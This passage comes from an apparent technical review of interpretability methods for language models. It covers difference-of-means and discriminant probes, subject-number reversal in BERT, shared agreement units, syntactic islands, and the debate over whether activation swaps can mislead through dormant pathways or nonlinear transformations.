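Arora and colleagues write that linear discriminant analysis "barely outperforms random features", even though it is meant to find the direction that best separates the two classes. One possible explanation is that the true discriminant points in a very different direction from the mean difference. Another is that 400 examples are too few to estimate the covariance matrix, whose estimate has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

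| Model | Width | Mean difference | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 128 | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Pythia 31M | 256 | 1.80 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 2.12 | 0.11 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 2.23 | 0.12 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 3.22 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 3.06 | 0.37 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 2.91 | 0.27 |

The discriminant does no better in the two narrowest models, whose widths are below 400, than in the wider models. This is evidence against a simple shortage of examples as the explanation for its performance.

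The estimate is noisy even with more examples than dimensions, but a rough calculation suggests that this noise doesn't explain why the discriminant scores only 0.11 in the 14M model and 0.08 in the 31M model. Suppose the 400 examples were independent and the activations varied equally in all directions, so that the true discriminant and the mean difference coincided. The squared cosine between the estimated discriminant and the mean difference would then be about 1 − p/n for width p and n examples, which is 0.68 for the 14M model and 0.36 for the 31M model. This squared cosine equals the share of the mean difference that a swap transfers. If the effect of a swap is proportional to that share, the discriminant should score about 0.7 in both models.

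However, the 400 examples are far from independent. The templates draw on test suites with fewer than 50 items each, so the same words recur often. Pythia also processes text from left to right, so its activation at "author" depends only on "The author" and is the same in every example that begins that way. If the training set contains only a few dozen different subjects, the covariance at that position has no inverse even at a width of 128. This problem should be smaller at later positions, where the activation depends on more words, and the score already uses the best position in each layer. The results from the narrow models therefore weaken the explanation that there were too few examples, but don't rule it out.

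The explanation from the angle is harder to check because Arora and colleagues report no angles. In the 6.9B model, the discriminant has about 9% of the mean difference's effect. If later layers read the property along the mean difference, an angle of about 72 degrees between the two directions would produce that result, since its squared cosine is about 0.09. That angle is plausible because the weights of the probes for helpful reasoning states in Llama 3.1 8B were at a similar angle to the mean difference. But the angle is inferred from the weak effect, so it can't also be evidence for what causes that effect.

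The average also hides large differences between tasks. These are the 6.9B scores for the three subject–verb tasks:

| Beginning | Mean difference | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| The guard that hated the manager | 3.56 | 2.22 |
| The guard that the customers hated | 4.31 | 2.10 |
| The guard behind the managers | 3.44 | 0.04 |

The discriminant has at least about half the effect of the mean difference in the first two tasks and almost no effect in the third. The model's width and the number of training examples are the same in all three tasks, so neither alone can explain this difference. Each template produces its own pattern of variation, which could change both the true angle and the quality of the covariance estimate.

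To tune the probes, Arora and colleagues fitted logistic regression with different penalties on large weights. In the 31M model, the score was 1.77 without a penalty, 2.26 with a moderate one and 1.90 with the strongest. A strong penalty turns the weights towards the mean difference, which scored 1.80, so the most effective direction seems to lie between the mean difference and an unpenalised classifier. But even the unpenalised classifier scored far higher than the discriminant, which scored 0.08, so a direction can be chosen to separate classes and still be effective.

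The discriminant probably scores low for two reasons. Its formula multiplies by the inverse of a poorly estimated covariance, which gives large weights to directions that hardly vary in the training examples, and the true discriminant also points in a different direction from the mean difference. Regularising the covariance by adding a constant to its diagonal would probably improve the score a lot, but CausalGym does not include a discriminant fitted this way. Using many more sentences with more varied words would help separate the two causes. If the score stayed low, the difference in direction would be the better explanation. Until someone runs such a test, the result is a good reason not to use an unregularised discriminant for edits, but weak evidence about whether models use the true discriminant direction for syntax.

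### Reversing the number of the subject in BERT

*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) provides the clearest positive result about a single syntactic property. Hao and Linzen gave BERT sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy" and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are" in the gap.

They first used iterative nullspace projection to find a few directions, b₁ to b_k, that distinguish singular from plural subjects. Instead of erasing these directions, they moved each activation to the other side:

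new h = h − α[(h·b₁)b₁ + … + (h·b_k)b_k]

With α = 1, this is ordinary erasure. With α = 2, it replaces each component with its negative. If those components encode number, the model should then treat a singular subject as plural and usually choose the wrong verb. This is a stricter test than erasure, which only removes the information and should leave the model choosing the right verb about half the time.

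Before the edit, BERT predicted the right verb in 91.7% of sentences. After Hao and Linzen edited all positions at layer 8, it predicted the wrong verb in 84.6%. They got similar results with 25 versions of BERT that started from different random weights. The largest effect in an earlier study that used the same sentences was 35 percentage points.

The effect depended on where the edit was made. Changing only the subject's activation at layer 8 reduced accuracy to 57.5%. Accuracy fell no further because some sentences contain a second clue to the subject's number. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that "author" is singular. Editing the subject alone had no effect on such sentences, and neither did editing both the subject and "admires", so BERT must have copied the information to other positions as well. In sentences without a second clue, editing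 the subject alone in any layer from 0 to 6 reduced accuracy almost to zero.

In layers 10 to 12, the directions found at the subject stopped working. Hao and Linzen then fitted new directions at the position of the missing verb and edited that position, which lowered accuracy at layer 12 to 7.6%. Testing only the subject's position would have wrongly suggested that the top layers do not use a linear encoding of number.

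To check for side effects, they edited words other than nouns and verbs along the same eight directions. BERT predicted those words no worse than before, whereas editing them along eight random directions increased perplexity by a factor of 52.8 on average. This is good evidence that the edit is specific to number. The comparison would be fairer if both edits changed the activations by the same amount. Words without grammatical number may have only small components along the number directions, so the edit may hardly move them.

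The main results also use α = 5, which reverses the sign of the components and makes them four times as large, so some of the edited activations may lie outside the range that BERT normally produces. Smaller values of α gave weaker effects with the same pattern. Swapping in the value from a plural sentence would avoid this problem because BERT computed that value itself.

Hao and Linzen conclude that the linear encoding "determines" how BERT conjugates verbs. This is close to correct for the sentences they tested, but those sentences all follow the same template. Hao and Linzen acknowledge that in ordinary text the verb might also depend on other things, such as which words usually occur together.

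Swaps that work on template text can fail much more often on ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues used template-generated film reviews to find directions for positive and negative sentiment in Pythia 1.4B. Swapping along the probe's direction reversed the model's preference in 86.4% of cases on reviews from the template, but in only 16.8% on phrases from real reviews. For the direction found by alignment search, the figures were 100% and 53.5%.

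### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

Besides subject–verb agreement, English determiners agree with their nouns ("this book", "these books") and reflexive pronouns agree with their antecedents ("the girl saw herself"). If a model has a general representation of agreement, it should use some of the same mechanisms for all three.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, using seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit here is one entry of the residual stream at one layer. For each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, they used half of the sentences to select the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they repeated the selection on the other half, they found 63–95% of the same units, where chance would give 1%.

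They then measured how many of these units different phenomena have in common:

| Kind of agreement | With the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject–verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Reflexive and other pronouns | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Agreement phenomena therefore share more units with each other than with other grammatical phenomena. Gemma 3, the only model tested in other languages, showed a similar but less uniform pattern in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, the more similar two languages' grammars were, the more units they shared for subject–verb agreement.

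The models appear to use these units, because setting them to zero lowered accuracy on the matching phenomenon by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 points in Gemma.

This is an erasure test, so the edit can damage more than its target. It also tests each phenomenon's own units, not the units that phenomena share. A direct test of sharing would remove the units for determiner–noun agreement and measure the effect on verbs. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analyses as mainly correlational and call for further tests of this kind.

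It is also uncertain whether the units respond specifically to agreement. A control experiment replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, and selected the units that responded most. Their overlap with the agreement units was 13.3%, not far below the 15.3% overlap between pronoun agreement and other kinds of agreement. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to unexpected words in general. The study supports the claim that agreement is a meaningful category inside these models, but it provides little evidence about whether they encode agreement along a shared direction, because it examines only individual entries of the activation.

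### A direction for syntactic islands

Swaps can also test whether one direction works across different constructions. Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, studied sentences in which a word like "what" belongs to a gap later in the sentence:

- I know what she smiled at.
- I know what she looked down and saw.
- I know what she hates art and loves.

In the first sentence, "what" is the object of "at", so it is linked to the gap after "at". Most English speakers accept the second sentence but find the third odd. Linguists call a phrase that resists such a link, like "hates art and loves", a syntactic island. People accept these sentences to varying degrees, and the strength of the link also varied in the 25 language models that Boguraev and Mahowald tested. Human ratings correlated with the strength of a model's link between "what" and the gap at 0.54 to 0.80.

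They then used alignment search on three small models: GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 0.5B. They used simple pairs to find directions, such as "I saw what she got", which can end there, and "I saw that she got", which needs an object. Next they swapped along the same directions in sentences with "and", without further training. The swaps worked better in sentences where the model linked "what" to the gap more strongly.

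Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the models process all these sentences with the same mechanism, which islands block to different degrees. The transfer to new sentences is important evidence for this, because a direction that alignment search had merely fitted to its training pairs would not be expected to work in another construction. The correlation is less informative, because swaps would have less effect in islands whatever the reason for the model's behaviour. If a model barely distinguishes "what" from "that" in an island, even replacing the whole activation can have little effect on its prediction.

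They also searched for a direction that turns the blocking on and off, using pairs like "I saw what she looked down and saw" and "I saw what she baked cookies and won". They trained on six phrases of each kind. Other phrases, including ones of intermediate acceptability, fell along this direction in roughly the order of the model's preferences.

But this direction may not represent syntactic structure. A simple classifier that received only fixed word vectors for the first verb phrase, such as "looked down" or "baked cookies", told the two kinds apart perfectly in 16 phrases. The direction could reflect whether the phrase has an object, as "baked cookies" does and "looked down" doesn't. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that they can't rule out such surface features. Testing acceptable phrases that have an object would help separate the explanations.

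### Swaps that activate a dormant pathway

A successful swap shows that changing the activation along a direction changes the prediction. It doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the difference with a small network that copies its input. For an input x, its hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and its output is

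output = 2 × second entry + third entry

The network therefore uses only the third entry to carry x. The first entry also contains x but does not affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Now consider a swap along u = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two entries that play no part in the normal computation. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. The difference between the hidden layers is (4, 0, 4), and the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base:

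(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source input would give. The swap produces this match by using the first entry to detect the difference between the inputs and the second to change the output, a pathway that is inactive in normal use. It therefore hasn't found where the network stores x, although the matching output suggests that it has.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Using alignment search, they found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task. They propose checking such a direction by removing the part that does not affect the layer's output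 and repeating the swap. If the swap's effect mostly disappears, it depended on the removed part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, respond that this check can also reject a correct direction. In the copying network, (0, 0, 1) is correct because the third entry carries the signal. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction fails the check.

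The counterexample depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. A swap replaces a component completely only if the direction has length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the failure worse, which is wrong in this example. But their doubt about the check is still justified, because it can't identify the correct direction in this network with or without rescaling. With rescaling, the misleading direction also gives 5. Without it, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the correct direction's 1.8. The check may be more informative in a layer with many outputs.

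Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The swaps in feed-forward layers changed the model's answer to the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 solves the original task 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the swaps narrowed the gap between the two names' scores, which can shrink substantially without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as real facts about how a network represents information.

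For the claim that a model uses a property, the copying network matters more than the dispute over the word, because it proves that a perfectly successful swap can rely on a pathway the model never uses on real inputs. How often this happens in language models is an empirical question. Makelov and colleagues argue that swaps in the residual stream are less at risk than those inside feed-forward layers, where the hidden vector usually has many more dimensions than the output, so many of its directions have no effect on the output. CausalGym's swaps are all in the residual stream. Boguraev and Mahowald also made swaps inside the attention and feed-forward parts, so their feed-forward results need more caution.

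### Nonlinear swaps

All the swaps so far replace a component along a direction. If a model encodes a property nonlinearly, such a swap may fail even though the model uses the property. A more general method transforms the activation with a nonlinear function, replaces one entry of the result and then transforms it back.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that this freedom makes the test uninformative. Under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted transformation can match any network to any algorithm. Suppose a model gives every sentence a different activation but has learned nothing about grammar. The transformation could act as a lookup table of which sentences have singular subjects and which have plural ones. After a swap to plural, it could return any activation for which the model happens to predict "are". The swap would succeed every time because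 the transformation, not the model, distinguishes singular from plural subjects. In the paper's experiments, nonlinear swaps worked perfectly on the Mary and John task in language models with random weights.

Restricting swaps to a single direction greatly reduces this problem, although alignment search shows that even one direction can fit arbitrary words. The restriction also makes a failed swap hard to interpret. Hao and Linzen point out that their method can show that BERT uses a linear encoding but can never rule one out, because the encoding might lie along directions the method failed to find.
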